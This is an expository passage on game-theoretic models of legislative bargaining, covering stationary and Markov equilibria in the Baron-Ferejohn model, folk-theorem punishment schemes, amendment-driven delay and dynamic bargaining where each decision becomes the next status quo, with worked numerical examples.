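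The lottery that selects the proposer does not depend on earlier rounds, so every round begins in the same state. *Recognition without Replacement in Legislative* examines a rule under which nobody can propose again until the others have had a turn, so the state includes who has already proposed.

### The price of a vote

According to the class notes *Baron Ferejohn (1989)*, Baron and Ferejohn call an equilibrium stationary if each member's continuation value, the payoff they expect from the rest of the game, is the same in all equivalent subgames. Two subgames are equivalent if the agenda is the same, the same members could be picked next and everyone has the same available strategies.

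The stationary equilibrium takes only a few lines to derive. Before the lottery all members are in the same position, so suppose that they all expect the same payoff. If the first proposal always passes, these payoffs add up to one, and each equals 1/*n*. A member who helps to defeat a proposal can therefore look forward to 1/*n* in the next round, which is worth δ/*n* today. That is the price of a vote. The proposer's own vote is free, so a majority requires (*n* − 1)/2 more, and the proposer keeps

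1 − δ(*n* − 1)/(2*n*).

With five members and δ = 0.9, a member needs a share of at least 0.18 to vote for a proposal. The proposer gives 0.18 to each of two members, gives the other two nothing and keeps 0.64. Before the lottery, each member has a one-in-five chance of receiving 0.64 and a two-in-five chance of receiving 0.18, so each expects 0.128 + 0.072 = 0.2, as supposed. No proposer can do better. If the proposer offered either partner only 0.17, the proposal would fail and the proposer would be left with a prospect worth 0.18. Giving a share to a third partner would reduce the proposer's own share to gain a vote that the proposal doesn't need.

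Under unanimity, with the same lottery, the proposer would have to give a share to all four colleagues and would keep only 0.28. The proposer keeps much more under majority rule because the members compete to be included. Under this rule, the proposer keeps at least half of the unit however large the legislature is, and keeps more when members are more impatient. At δ = 0.5, the proposer gives 0.1 for each vote and keeps 0.8.

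Stationarity does not determine which two members get the payments. The proposer might choose them at random, or the five might sit in a circle, with each proposer always paying the next two members clockwise. In the circle, every member receives 0.18 from two of the other four possible proposers, so expected payoffs are the same under both rules. More generally, Eraslan (2002) proved in *Uniqueness of stationary equilibrium payoffs in the Baron-Ferejohn model* that whenever a proposal can pass without unanimous consent, each member's expected payoff is the same in every stationary equilibrium, even if some members are more patient or more likely to propose than others.

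Eraslan also showed that, when all members are equally patient, a greater chance of proposing never lowers a member's payoff, though it may not raise it. Suppose three members have δ = 0.9, and the lottery picks member 1 with probability 0.4 and each of the others with probability 0.3. If member 1 expected more than the others, they would have to offer more for member 1's vote than for each other's, so neither would seek it. In equilibrium, members 2 and 3 include member 1 in only about 30 per cent of their proposals, which exactly offsets member 1's extra chances to propose, and all three expect one third. Member 1 expects more than one third only if the probability of proposing exceeds 0.476, when the other two never include member 1 in their proposals.

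### Votes that change nothing

This derivation assumed that members vote for a proposal when it gives them at least what they expect to get if it fails. The assumption is needed because neither subgame perfection nor the Markov restriction implies this behaviour when members vote simultaneously.

Suppose all five members plan to vote yes on everything, and whoever proposes asks for the whole unit. The other four members then vote for a bill that gives them nothing. If one of them voted no instead, the bill would still pass four to one. No member can gain by changing their vote alone, so the plan is an equilibrium. It is Markov because nobody responds to earlier rounds.

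The same method can support any division. For example, every proposer could propose (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), and every legislator could vote for it and against any other proposal. A rival proposal would lose by five votes to none, so no legislator could change the result by switching their vote, and a proposer would gain nothing by offering it. These strategies can be Markov because a Markov strategy allows a vote to depend on the current proposal. The Markov restriction therefore excludes no division in this game without a further assumption about voting.

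Models usually also assume that members vote as if their own vote were decisive. Each member compares the share on offer with the discounted continuation value and votes for whichever is larger. Political economists call such votes stage-undominated. A vote is weakly dominated if the alternative never does worse and sometimes does better, and "stage" means that the comparison covers a single ballot, holding fixed what everyone will do afterwards. For a member who would get nothing from a bill and 0.18 from its defeat, voting yes is weakly dominated because it loses 0.18 if the vote is decisive and gains nothing otherwise.

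Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin reach a similar restriction by allowing for mistakes. In a Markov trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, each player has a small chance of making an unintended move, and the theorist looks at what happens as that chance goes to zero. If each member in the earlier plan, where everyone votes yes on everything, presses the wrong button one time in a hundred, Member 2's vote is decisive when exactly two of the other four vote no, which has a probability of about 0.0006. The vote matters only in that case, and voting no then brings 0.18 instead of nothing. Member 2 therefore votes no, as do the others who would get nothing, and the bill fails.

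In Baron and Ferejohn's model, members vote publicly, one after another. Suppose three of five members strictly prefer that the bill fail. If one of those three votes last with the count tied at two, that member will vote no, and reasoning backward from there shows that the bill fails. Some votes still don't affect the result, and for those Baron and Ferejohn also rule out dominated choices.

In *Models in Political Economy*, Osborne (2025) is wary of refinements because studying only some of a model's equilibria leaves open whether the others have the same properties. The book still assumes undominated behaviour in several voting models. The case for that assumption is stronger than the case for stationarity. A member may have good reason to respond to a colleague's past greedy proposal, but one who votes against their own interest whenever the vote cannot matter is not responding to anything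 in particular.

### Making refusal pay

When members vote as if decisive, strategies that depend on past proposals and votes can stop a proposal only if enough members gain by refusing it. Shaked's construction had to reward only one disappointed responder. Under majority rule with five members, stopping a proposal takes three votes, so any reward for refusing has to satisfy three people at once.

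Baron and Ferejohn proved that when legislators can punish past proposals and votes, any division of the unit can often be the outcome of a subgame perfect equilibrium. The class notes state the theorem for *n* ≥ 5 members and δ strictly between (*n* + 2)/(2(*n* − 1)) and 1. With five members the lower bound is 0.875, so δ = 0.9 is just enough.

The strategies resemble Shaked's in that members start out expecting the target division. Whoever the lottery picks proposes the expected division, and everybody votes for it. If the proposer departs from it in any way, a majority votes the proposal down, and the next proposer is supposed to offer a division that gives the offender nothing and rewards those who refused.

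The theorem leaves some freedom in choosing the reward. In one rule that works for five members, the blockers are the three colleagues offered least in the rogue proposal, with ties going to the lower-numbered member. In the next round, each blocker gets their share from the rogue proposal plus a third of what is left of the unit after those three shares are subtracted. The offender and the remaining member get nothing.

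In one example, the target gives everything to member 1, and the lottery picks member 2 to propose. Member 2 is supposed to offer the whole unit to member 1 but instead proposes to keep 0.04 and give 0.24 to each of the others. Members 1, 3 and 4 are the blockers. In the next round, each expects the 0.24 they were offered plus a third of the remaining 0.28, which makes one third of the unit. That is worth 0.3 today, more than the 0.24 on offer, so the blockers vote no and the proposal fails by three votes to two. Member 2 gets nothing, the same as they would have got by following the plan.

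A proposal can fail even when it concentrates the money on just enough members to form a majority. Suppose that member 2 offers 0.48 each to members 3 and 4, keeps 0.04 and leaves members 1 and 5 with nothing. The blockers are now members 1, 3 and 5. The proposal offered them 0.48 in total, so they split the remaining 0.52 equally and each gets 0.173 more than it gave them. Member 3 therefore expects 0.653, worth 0.588 today, and turns down 0.48. Member 4 received the same offer but will get no reward, so member 4 votes yes. The proposal still fails because the reward leads member 3 to vote no with members 1 and 5.

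A proposer who deviates cannot evade this rule when δ = 0.9. The other four members share at most one unit, so the three who are offered least have at most 0.75 between them. The whole unit next round is worth 0.9 today, enough to give each of those three more than the current offer.

The reward alone must be enough to make each blocker vote no, because a yes vote would pass the proposal and end the game, leaving no chance to punish the blocker. The members who must deliver the reward can be punished, because the game is still going on when their turn comes. If the lottery picks member 5 after the first rogue proposal above, member 5 should propose one third each for members 1, 3 and 4. If member 5 proposes anything else, member 5 becomes the new offender, three blockers vote the proposal down, and member 5 gets nothing. The same rule applies to each later proposer, however many misbehave.

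The theorem's condition guarantees that every division is possible, but this construction works with a slightly smaller δ. Of the other *n* − 1 members, (*n* + 1)/2 must refuse, and the offers to them can total as much as (*n* + 1)/(2(*n* − 1)), or 0.75 when *n* = 5. The reward rule works whenever δ is at least that large. The table compares the two thresholds for δ in legislatures of different sizes, along with the proposer's share in the stationary equilibrium at δ = 0.9.

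| Members | Proposer's stationary share | Largest total the blockers can have been offered | Threshold for δ in the theorem's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 7 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 51 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 101 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.515 |

Both figures approach one half as the legislature grows, whereas Shaked's threshold under unanimity falls toward zero. Even so, a large legislature whose members are reasonably patient can support any division.

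### Punishing a vote

The blockers in this scheme respond to rewards that depend on the failed proposal. If votes are public, members can also respond to how each colleague voted, which makes it much easier to get members to reject a proposal.

Suppose everyone expects equal fifths, but member 2 proposes 0.6 for member 3 and 0.4 for member 2. All five plan to vote no and return to equal fifths in the next round. If exactly one member votes yes, however, the next division gives that member 0.04 and the others 0.24 each. Member 3 would gain if the proposal passed, but one yes vote cannot pass it. Voting yes alone would reduce member 3's share next round from 0.2 to 0.04, a loss of 0.144 after discounting. Member 3 therefore votes no, even though the proposal offers three times the share member 3 expects.

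In a game without public votes, the as-if-decisive rule would exclude this no vote as absurd. Here member 3's vote also affects how colleagues treat member 3 afterwards, and voting no is strictly better given what the others are doing. The no vote is therefore undominated in the game as a whole, although it looks perverse if one considers only whether the bill passes.

Osborne (2025), in *Bargaining*, works out how much depends on what members can see. With no restriction on voting, every alternative is the outcome of a subgame perfect equilibrium. If the votes are observable, most alternatives remain possible even when every vote must be undominated. If members can observe only whether a proposal passed, Osborne's result for dividing a fixed amount adds the condition that members are sufficiently patient, and every division is again possible. Secret ballots thus remove one instrument of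 punishment, but patient members can make do with the other, which is to reward people for the defeat of a proposal without knowing who defeated it. (Patience has a very different effect when members choose a point on a line, such as a tax rate, instead of dividing money.)

When votes are public, a small group can defeat the scheme by coordinating. Members 2 and 3 cannot pass their bill alone, but if they gave a third member part of the 0.6 and all three trusted one another to vote yes, the bill would pass and the game would end before anyone could retaliate. Subgame perfection does not require strategies to withstand such joint deviations. The reward scheme in the previous section is less vulnerable to them, because each of the three blockers does better by refusing, whatever they believe about the others.

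### Punishers with nothing at stake

Baron and Ferejohn did not consider their own folk theorem a satisfactory prediction. One reservation is that every proposer has to know what happened in earlier rounds, which is hard to believe if δ stands for the chance of re-election and new members keep arriving. The other is that the punishments are only weakly credible, according to *BPP Field Exam 2006 Answers* (2011), because a member who has to punish may do no better by punishing than by not punishing. If others expect that some members won't punish, the equilibrium can unravel.

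The five-member example shows how often the promised reward could fail before the blockers would accept. After member 2 proposes to keep 0.04, members 1, 3 and 4 refuse because they expect a third each in the next round. But there is a two-in-five chance that the lottery will pick member 2 or member 5, who get nothing from that division or from any other proposal they might make. Suppose these two carry out the reward only half the time, and the blockers expect nothing when they don't. The chance of getting the reward in the next round is then 0.8. Since a third in the next round is worth 0.3 now, refusing is worth 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, the same as member 2's offer. If members 2 and 5 carried out the reward less often, the blockers would accept.

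A small payment to the punishers weakens this objection, though, because it removes their indifference, as it did in Shaked's construction. The new division can leave 0.02 each for the offender and the fifth member, and share the remaining 0.96 among the blockers by the same rule as before. In the example, each blocker now gets 0.32, worth 0.288 today, which is still more than 0.24. Member 5, if picked, gets 0.02 by proposing the expected division and the equivalent of 0.018 by proposing anything else. This version supports every target that gives each member at least 0.02, and a smaller payment would work for targets that give somebody less.

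Indifference is therefore a decisive objection only to divisions that leave someone with nothing. In the repaired version, member 5 gains only 0.002 by doing as expected, so a slight sympathy for member 2 could outweigh the incentive. A larger payment gives a larger incentive but leaves less for the blockers. As in Shaked's scheme, any departure triggers the full punishment, even one in which the proposer takes less than the plan allows. The reservation about memory also remains, because changing the payments does not help a newcomer learn of an old offence.

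### Three members

For three members, the first row of the table, the theorem's formula gives 5/4, which no discount factor can exceed, so the theorem starts at five members. With three members, a proposer needs only one vote besides their own, so both of the others must refuse to stop a proposal. If the proposer keeps 0.09 and offers each colleague 0.455, the two offers add up to 0.91, but the whole unit next round is worth only 0.9. No reward can therefore make both colleagues refuse, and at least one accepts if each votes as if their own vote were decisive.

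A proposer in a three-member committee can therefore always secure nearly 1 − δ, which is 0.1 here. The players cannot sustain a division that gives the proposer nothing, however they use the history. This minimum falls toward zero as the members become more patient, so a wide range of outcomes is still possible.

Herings, Meshalkin and Predtetchinski (2018), in *Subgame perfect equilibria in majoritarian bargaining*, worked out exactly which payoffs are possible for every value of the discount factor δ. They were motivated by laboratory experiments in which people make offers quite unlike the stationary ones and sometimes fail to agree at once. In the stationary equilibrium with three members, the proposer offers δ/3 to one colleague and nothing to the other, and the offer passes immediately. Herings and colleagues showed that for any division that gives all three members something, there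 is a discount factor at which a member proposes it and the committee accepts it in some subgame perfect equilibrium. For example, selfish and fully rational players who respond to the past can agree on an equal split.

They also proved that any amount of delay is possible, by constructing equilibria in which the committee is certain to disagree for any chosen number of rounds before it agrees. Such delay requires patience, because the first proposer can secure a minimum share by making a generous offer at once. Suppose the plan is to reject everything for twelve rounds and then split the unit equally. At δ = 0.9, one third after twelve rounds is worth 0.094 today, which is less than the proposer's minimum, so the plan cannot be an equilibrium. At δ = 0.99, the minimum is only about 0.01, and by the same comparison the proposer would be willing to wait up to 348 rounds.

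With five members and δ = 0.9, there is no such limit on delay, because a proposer who tries to settle early can be left with nothing, which is worse than any positive share, no matter how late it comes. In the stationary equilibrium of the same game, by contrast, the first proposal always passes.

### Delay without memory

Many legislatures allow amendments, and *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining* (Britz and Gersbach, 2026) shows that these can cause long delays even when nobody's strategy depends on irrelevant history. A long delay is therefore not enough to show that legislators are responding to the past, although it is some evidence of this under a closed rule, which doesn't allow amendments.

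In the simpler of the games Britz and Gersbach study, the lottery picks a proposer as before and then a second member. The second member can endorse the proposal, which sends it to a vote, or replace it with an amendment. An amendment uses up a round, and another member can then endorse or amend it. Britz and Gersbach consider Markov strategies in which an amender takes the largest share and reshuffles the other shares at random.

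A proposer now needs both votes and endorsements. A member will vote yes for a small share, because defeating an endorsed proposal returns that member to a fresh lottery with everyone else. An endorsement requires a larger share, because the member who gives it passes up the chance to become the proposer. With 51 members and δ close to 1, the shares are 0.0196 for a vote and 0.054 for an endorsement. The proposer keeps 0.269, gives seven members enough to endorse and another 18 just enough to vote yes, and leaves 25 with nothing. The chance that the next member picked will endorse the proposal is therefore seven in 50, or 14 per cent, and the expected delay is a little over six rounds.

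The proposer gains from buying a seventh endorsement but not an eighth. An eighth would raise the chance of success by 1/50, and success is worth about 0.25 more to the proposer than losing the initiative, so the expected gain is about 0.0050. The proposer makes the extra payment of 0.034 only if someone endorses the proposal, which would now happen with probability 8/50, so the expected cost is about 0.0055. The proposer therefore knowingly accepts a high risk of amendment, as does every amender who takes over.

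Baron and Ferejohn had predicted less delay under an open rule. In their analysis, a patient proposer in a legislature of this size buys 25 endorsements, so each round has an even chance of success and the expected delay is one round. Britz and Gersbach trace the difference to an assumption that anyone willing to vote for a proposal would also endorse it. A member offered 0.0196 will vote for the proposal if it reaches a vote, but would rather amend it if given the chance.

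The figures below compare the two rules, using Britz and Gersbach's calculations for 51 members. Expected payoffs are calculated after the lottery has picked the first proposer.

| Discount factor and rule | Share the proposer asks for | Proposer's expected payoff | Expected payoff of each other member | Expected delay in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.5, closed | 0.755 | 0.755 | 0.0049 | 0 |
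| δ = 0.5, open | 0.471 | 0.096 | 0.0047 | 4 |
| δ close to 1, closed | 0.510 | 0.510 | 0.0098 | 0 |
| δ close to 1, open | 0.269 | 0.054 | 0.0189 | 6.14 |

When members are very patient, the delay barely reduces the value of the unit, and the open rule spreads the benefits more evenly. At δ = 0.5, the delay reduces the unit's expected value by two thirds. Everyone is then worse off than under a closed rule, even the members whom the proposer treats more generously.

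Delay also grows with the size of the legislature. In a legislature of *n* very patient members, where *n* is at least nine, a proposer buys close to √*n* endorsements. With 435 members, as in the United States House of Representatives, the formula gives 21 endorsers and an expected delay of nearly 20 rounds. Britz and Gersbach derive these results for one tractable family of stationary strategies and leave open whether other stationary equilibria behave differently. Eraslan's result that stationary payoffs are unique applies to the closed rule, so a researcher who insists on Markov strategies may still have to choose among equilibria under an open rule.

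## What happens when today's decision becomes tomorrow's status quo?

In the legislatures described so far, the first agreement ends the game. But laws on pensions, taxes or welfare benefits stay in force until the legislature replaces them. Members who vote on such a law are also choosing the starting point for the next round of bargaining.

Suppose three members divide a new dollar in every period. The status quo is the division they used last period. As in Baron and Ferejohn's game, a lottery picks who proposes a division, and a majority can pass it. If it passes, it applies to this period's dollar and becomes the new status quo. If it fails, the old status quo applies again. Each member cares about the discounted total of their own shares and votes as if their vote were decisive.

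The status quo is now part of the state, because it determines what everyone gets if a proposal fails. A Markov strategy may therefore respond to what the members enacted last period, but not to who proposed it or who voted for it. A failed proposal still doesn't change the state, so a Markov strategy cannot directly copy the punishments in Baron and Ferejohn's folk theorem, which all followed failed proposals. But a member who gets a selfish division enacted does change the state, and the others may react to that.

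### The proposer takes everything

Kalandrakis (2001), in *On The Centrality of Policy Outcomes in Dynamic Majoritarian Bargaining Games*, found a Markov perfect equilibrium in which, after a short transition, whoever proposes takes the whole dollar. The published version, *A three-player dynamic majoritarian bargaining game* (2004), establishes this for every discount factor and every initial division. By contrast, Baron had shown earlier, in 1996, that policies on a line, such as a tax rate, move toward the median member's favourite, and earlier simulations with two-dimensional policies had also produced moderate outcomes.

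Once one member has the whole dollar, the pattern is easy to sustain. Suppose the status quo is (1, 0, 0) and member 2 proposes (0, 1, 0). Member 3 gets nothing this period either way, and has the same prospects afterwards because next period's proposer will take everything under either status quo. Member 3 is therefore indifferent and, in this equilibrium, votes yes.

Members may give up money to reach this point because the new status quo makes it cheaper for them to win a later vote. Let δ = 0.9, and suppose the status quo is (0.65, 0.30, 0.05) and member 1 proposes (1, 0, 0). Member 3 votes yes and loses 0.05. If the old status quo survives and member 3 proposes next period, member 3 has to give 0.30 to member 2 and can keep only 0.70. If the status quo is (1, 0, 0), member 2 has nothing to lose and will let member 3 take the whole dollar. Member 3 proposes next period with probability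 one third, so the extra 0.30 is worth 0.9 × 0.30 / 3 = 0.09 today. Effects in later periods add about 0.009, for a total gain of 0.099.

From equal thirds, the first proposer keeps 0.767 and gives 0.233 to one partner. The partner accepts less than the 0.333 they already have because leaving the third member with nothing improves the partner's prospects. If the partner proposes next, the third member will let them take the whole dollar. If the third member proposes next, the third member will have to offer the partner 0.233 again. These better prospects are worth exactly the 0.1 that the partner gives up. In the following period, one of the two members with a positive share has a two-in-three chance of proposing and taking everything. Kalandrakis calculates that the expected time before somebody takes the whole dollar is at most two and a half periods.

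In Baron and Ferejohn's game with three members and the same δ, the proposer has to give a partner 0.30. The proposer does better when today's division becomes tomorrow's status quo, because a member excluded today will accept a smaller share for their vote tomorrow. Kalandrakis suggests that this may be why legislatures often bargain over budgets with a fixed fallback, such as zero spending, instead of last year's division.

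### A coalition that lasts

In *Dynamic Coalitions*, Baron and Bowen (2013) study the same game and find a very different Markov perfect equilibrium, in which two members form a coalition in the first period and split every dollar equally from then on.

The strategies use three divisions: (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 0.5). A proposer who gets half under one of these divisions proposes to keep it. Any other proposer tosses a coin to choose which of the other two members to offer half. Indifferent members vote for the status quo.

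Suppose that δ = 0.9 and the status quo is (0.5, 0.5, 0). Members 1 and 2 can each expect half a dollar in every period, a discounted total of 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. Member 1, if picked by the lottery, could propose (1, 0, 0). The proposal would pass, because member 3 gets nothing under the present coalition and would vote to end it. But the new status quo would not be one of the three half-and-half divisions, so the next proposer would form a new coalition. Member 1 would have a one-in-three chance of being that proposer and a one-in-three chance of being chosen as the partner. The expected share is therefore one third per period, a discounted total of 3.33 from the next period onward. Taking the whole dollar is worth 1 + 0.9 × 3.33 = 4, which is less than 5, so member 1 keeps the coalition.

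In general, the defector gains half a dollar now and loses δ/(6(1 − δ)) later. The gain and loss are equal at δ = 3/4, and the coalition is stable when its members are more patient than that. Member 3 cannot break up the coalition by making a better offer. Even the whole dollar for one period would be worth only 4 to member 2. If member 3 offers half, member 2 is indifferent and votes for the status quo.

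The table compares the two equilibria at δ = 0.9.

| Status quo | Proposer | Kalandrakis's equilibrium | Baron and Bowen's equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | Member 1 | Takes 0.767 and gives one partner 0.233 | Takes 0.5 and gives one partner 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | Member 1 | Takes the whole dollar | Keeps the status quo |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | Member 3 | Offers 0.5 to member 1 or 2, who accepts | Offers 0.5 to member 1 or 2, who refuses |
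| (1, 0, 0) | Member 2 | Takes the whole dollar | Takes 0.5 and gives one partner 0.5 |

In the third row, member 3 makes the same offer in both equilibria, but the member who receives it breaks the tie in opposite ways. The predicted long-run outcomes are very different, even though the rules, preferences and discount factor are identical and both equilibria use Markov strategies.

Baron and Bowen's equilibrium works much like the threat to end cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, except that a successful defection changes the status quo, so a Markov strategy can respond to it. But the response is crude. Member 2, the victim, faces the same reduced future as member 1 and also gets nothing in the period of the defection, while member 3, who voted for the defection, benefits from it.

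Baron and Bowen describe this as collective punishment and argue that Markov strategies cannot punish members selectively. That is slightly too strong, because a Markov strategy could treat whoever has the whole dollar worse than the others. But it cannot distinguish a member who proposed taking the dollar from one who received it on somebody else's proposal.

A lasting coalition may include more than a bare majority. Bowen and Zahran (2012), in *On dynamic compromise*, find Markov equilibria in which more members than necessary receive a share, provided that the members are neither too patient nor too impatient and the initial division is not too unequal. The compromise depends on the danger that an unequal division would start a spiral toward no compromise, which matters to the legislators because they dislike risk. For instance, if the value of a share is its square root, equal thirds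 are worth 0.577 to each member in every period, while a one-in-three chance of the whole dollar is worth 0.333. Members who care only about their average share would value the two equally. Bowen and Zahran also find that compromise is possible for a wider range of discount factors in larger legislatures.

### Laws that waste money

In the models discussed so far, the members divide the whole dollar. In *Bargaining in Standing Committees with an Endogenous Default*, Anesi and Seidmann (2015) let them leave part of it unused and show that members can waste money permanently in a Markov equilibrium.

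In a three-member example, the members settle only on (1/3, 1/3, 1/6), (1/6, 1/3, 1/3) or (1/3, 1/6, 1/3), each of which wastes a sixth of the dollar. If the status quo is one of these divisions, nobody can change it. If it is not, member 1 proposes the first division, member 2 the second and member 3 the third, and any of these proposals passes.

Suppose that δ = 0.95, the status quo is (1/3, 1/3, 1/6), and somebody proposes (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Everyone would get more this period, and nothing would go to waste. But (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) is not on the list, so next period's proposer would replace it, and each member would have a one-in-three chance of getting only a sixth from then on. The expected share would be 5/18, or 0.278. Member 1's discounted average payoff from the proposal is therefore 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.278 = 0.284, compared with 0.333 under the status quo. The same is true for member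 2, so the two of them vote the proposal down.

All three would prefer (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) if it could last, but members 1 and 2 cannot commit to keeping it. The equilibrium holds whenever δ is at least 12/13 (about 0.923), because members that patient would not take the risk even for a whole dollar in one period. With more patient members, the waste can come arbitrarily close to the whole dollar. For example, a similar list that gives two members one cent each and the third nothing wastes 98 cents every period and is stable when δ is about 0.997 or more.

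The third member in the status quo above gets a sixth of the dollar in every period but expects more if the arrangement ends. Baron and Bowen define the coalition as only those members who strictly prefer to preserve the status quo, so the third member is outside it. More people can therefore benefit from a law than would defend it.

Requiring unanimity removes both the waste and the multiplicity of Markov payoffs. If every member must consent, anyone can keep their current share for ever by refusing every change. Once the members have divided the whole dollar, nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, and the loser will refuse. The first complete division is therefore permanent, just as agreement is final in Baron and Ferejohn's game. Waste cannot last either, because a proposer can share out the unused money so that everyone gains, and nobody needs to fear a later loss.

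If the status quo gives everyone zero and δ = 0.9, a member who refuses the first proposal gets nothing this period and then a permanent share that averages one third. This is worth the same as a permanent 0.3 starting now, so the proposer gives 0.3 to each of the other two members and keeps 0.4. Anesi and Seidmann prove that the Markov payoffs under unanimity are unique and equal those of the one-decision game, even when members differ in patience or how likely they are to propose.

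### A continuum of equilibria

The same kind of list produces far more equilibria under majority rule. One such list, for a small number ε, contains three divisions, each of which starts from equal thirds, takes 2ε from one member and gives ε to each of the other two. When the status quo is not on the list, member 1 proposes the division that gives the smallest share to member 3, member 2 proposes the one that gives it to member 1, and member 3 proposes the one that gives it to member 2. Once a division on the list is in force, the two members with the larger shares keep it in place, because reopening the question would give each a one-in-three chance of a permanently smaller share.

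These strategies form an equilibrium when δ is above 1 − 1.5ε. The table gives some examples.

| ε | Shares of the three members, smallest first | The list is stable when δ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.313, 0.343, 0.343 | 0.985 |
| 0.05 | 0.233, 0.383, 0.383 | 0.925 |
| 0.10 | 0.133, 0.433, 0.433 | 0.85 |
| 1/6 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75 |

The last row contains Baron and Bowen's coalition, with the same threshold. At δ = 0.9, every ε from just above 0.067 to 1/6 gives a different equilibrium, so the smallest share can be anything from zero to almost 0.2. Members must be more patient when ε is smaller, because a member who risks losing less is easier to tempt with a large share for one period.

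Anesi and Duggan's *Existence and Indeterminacy of Markovian Equilibria in Dynamic Bargaining Games* (2017) extends this construction from dividing money to almost any kind of policy. The construction works near a given policy if small changes to that policy can raise or lower the payoffs of enough members independently of one another. The exact condition uses each member's gradient, the direction in which a small change of policy raises that member's payoff fastest. It requires a coalition that could still pass a proposal after losing any one of its members, and in which no member's gradient is a linear combination of the others'. This must remain true if any outsider replaces one particular member.

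With three members and majority rule, the coalition must include all three. The condition holds if they can leave money unspent, because each share can then be changed separately. If they must spend the whole dollar, any two shares determine the third, and Anesi and Duggan use a slightly different condition for that case. When either condition holds and the members are patient enough, there is a continuum of Markov equilibria whose permanent outcomes are as close as one likes to the chosen policy.

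If policy has at least as many dimensions as there are members, the first condition typically holds almost everywhere. If members are patient enough, permanent outcomes can then lie arbitrarily close to any policy in the interior of the feasible set. The construction behind this result fails when members choose a point on a line by majority vote and each has one favourite point and likes policies less the further they are from it. Researchers usually construct one Markov equilibrium and study how it changes with the members' patience or their chances to propose. Anesi and Duggan warn that the conclusions may reflect the choice of equilibrium more than the incentives in the game.

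### Does a Markov equilibrium exist?

Some games have a continuum of equilibria, but others may have none. The usual existence proofs for games with a changing state require the probabilities of tomorrow's states to vary smoothly with today's actions. Voting violates this requirement because a tiny change in a proposal can get it rejected, which leaves a completely different law in force.

Barring members from randomising can also rule out an equilibrium. Duggan (2011), in *Coalitional Bargaining Equilibria*, gives an example with three outcomes and δ = 0.9, in which the game ends when a proposal passes. Each member values one outcome at 2, another at 0.7 and the third at zero. The rankings form a cycle, so each outcome is one member's favourite, another's second choice and the remaining member's worst.

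If everyone proposed their favourite and it passed, a member offered their second choice could refuse and expect 0.9 × (2 + 0.7 + 0)/3 = 0.81, which is more than 0.7, so the proposal would fail. If everyone proposed their second choice, a proposer would get 0.7 and would do better to stay silent and wait for 0.81. In one equilibrium, each proposer offers their second choice with probability 0.39 and otherwise asks for their favourite, which fails. The delay lowers the value of waiting to exactly 0.7. Duggan proves that if members may randomise both proposals and votes, a stationary Markov equilibrium exists in a broad class of bargaining games with finitely many states, or infinitely many that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This covers a status quo measured in whole cents, but not one that can be any division of a dollar.

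In *Dynamic Legislative Policy Making*, Duggan and Kalandrakis (2010) prove that a Markov equilibrium exists for a continuous range of policies by adding two kinds of random disturbance to the model. Members' preferences shift slightly in every period, and everyone sees the shift before anyone makes a proposal. The next status quo also differs slightly from the policy just enacted, for example because roads wear out faster or slower than expected.

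The shifts in preferences mean that a proposer almost never has two equally good proposals. With the disturbance to the status quo, a small change in today's policy only slightly changes the probabilities of tomorrow's starting points, so members' expected future payoffs vary smoothly with that policy. Both disturbances can be arbitrarily small, as long as they are present. Duggan and Kalandrakis prove that a stationary Markov equilibrium then exists and that members have essentially no need to randomise in it. Their theorem does not rule out multiple equilibria.

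However, a small accident in carrying out the law will end an otherwise lasting coalition if its members treat every status quo other than an exact half-and-half split as a defection. Baron and Bowen find equilibria in which the coalition dissolves at the first such accident, and others in which the members tolerate a range of divisions. In some of these equilibria, the founder of the coalition gets a larger share than the partner. The founder could not do so under Baron and Bowen's original strategies. If the split were 0.6 to 0.4, the partner could wait for a turn to propose and offer 0.4 to the excluded member, who would accept, leaving the partner with 0.6.

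### What members can add by remembering who did it

In *Cooperation and punishment under repeated majority voting*, Epple and Riordan (1987) studied repeated division with history-dependent strategies. In their model, members punish a defector by excluding that person from every later division. This threat can make a wide range of allocations stable.

In one story, Senator James Buckley tried in committee to delete forty-four public works projects. The other members rejected all his amendments except the ones that cut projects in New York, his own state. A committee using Markov strategies could not have singled him out for proposing the other amendments, because failed amendments leave the law unchanged.

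Epple and Riordan call the wide range of possible outcomes a liability, because a theory that allows so many outcomes predicts little. They suggest assuming that members choose the agreement that would be best for them before they know their positions. Under certain conditions, that agreement divides the dollar equally in every period. They also concede that permanent banishment is unrealistic and that nobody ever carries it out in their equilibrium, whereas senators did retaliate.

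Anesi and Seidmann show that when members are patient and decide by majority rule, history-dependent strategies can sustain even (1, 0, 0) in every period, whoever proposes. Anyone who proposes something else gets nothing from then on, and the others share the later dollars as a reward for voting against the proposal. No Markov equilibrium can make (1, 0, 0) permanent. If members 2 and 3 expected nothing for ever, either could propose (0, 0.5, 0.5), and the proposal would pass because both would gain half a dollar today and could not get less than zero later.

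Punishing individuals can also make equilibria more efficient when members differ in patience. Suppose member 1 has a discount factor of 0.9 and member 2 has one of 0.5. If member 1 gives up 0.01 today for 0.015 tomorrow, member 1 gains 0.0035 and member 2 gains 0.0025 in today's value. If the discount factors all differ and members care only about their own average share, making every such trade eventually gives one member every dollar. Under majority rule, the other members will overturn that division unless they expect to be punished individually for trying.

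Anesi and Seidmann prove that when today's decision becomes tomorrow's status quo, every equilibrium is inefficient if strategies can respond only to the divisions enacted so far, even if members remember all of them. To reach an efficient outcome, members also have to know who proposed a change or who voted for it. In the one-decision game, by contrast, the stationary equilibrium is efficient, and history-dependent strategies can cause wasteful delay.

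The Markov restriction therefore does little to narrow the possible permanent divisions when decisions need only a majority and members are patient. Anesi and Seidmann's results imply that, if members are patient enough, any division giving something to at least a majority can be permanent in some Markov equilibrium. The restriction excludes permanent divisions that leave a majority with nothing. It also excludes plans to keep one division for a fixed number of periods and then switch to another, because the status quo is the same in each of those periods. The restriction narrows the outcomes much more under unanimity, where Markov payoffs are unique but history-dependent strategies can give every dollar to any one member, however impatient the members are.

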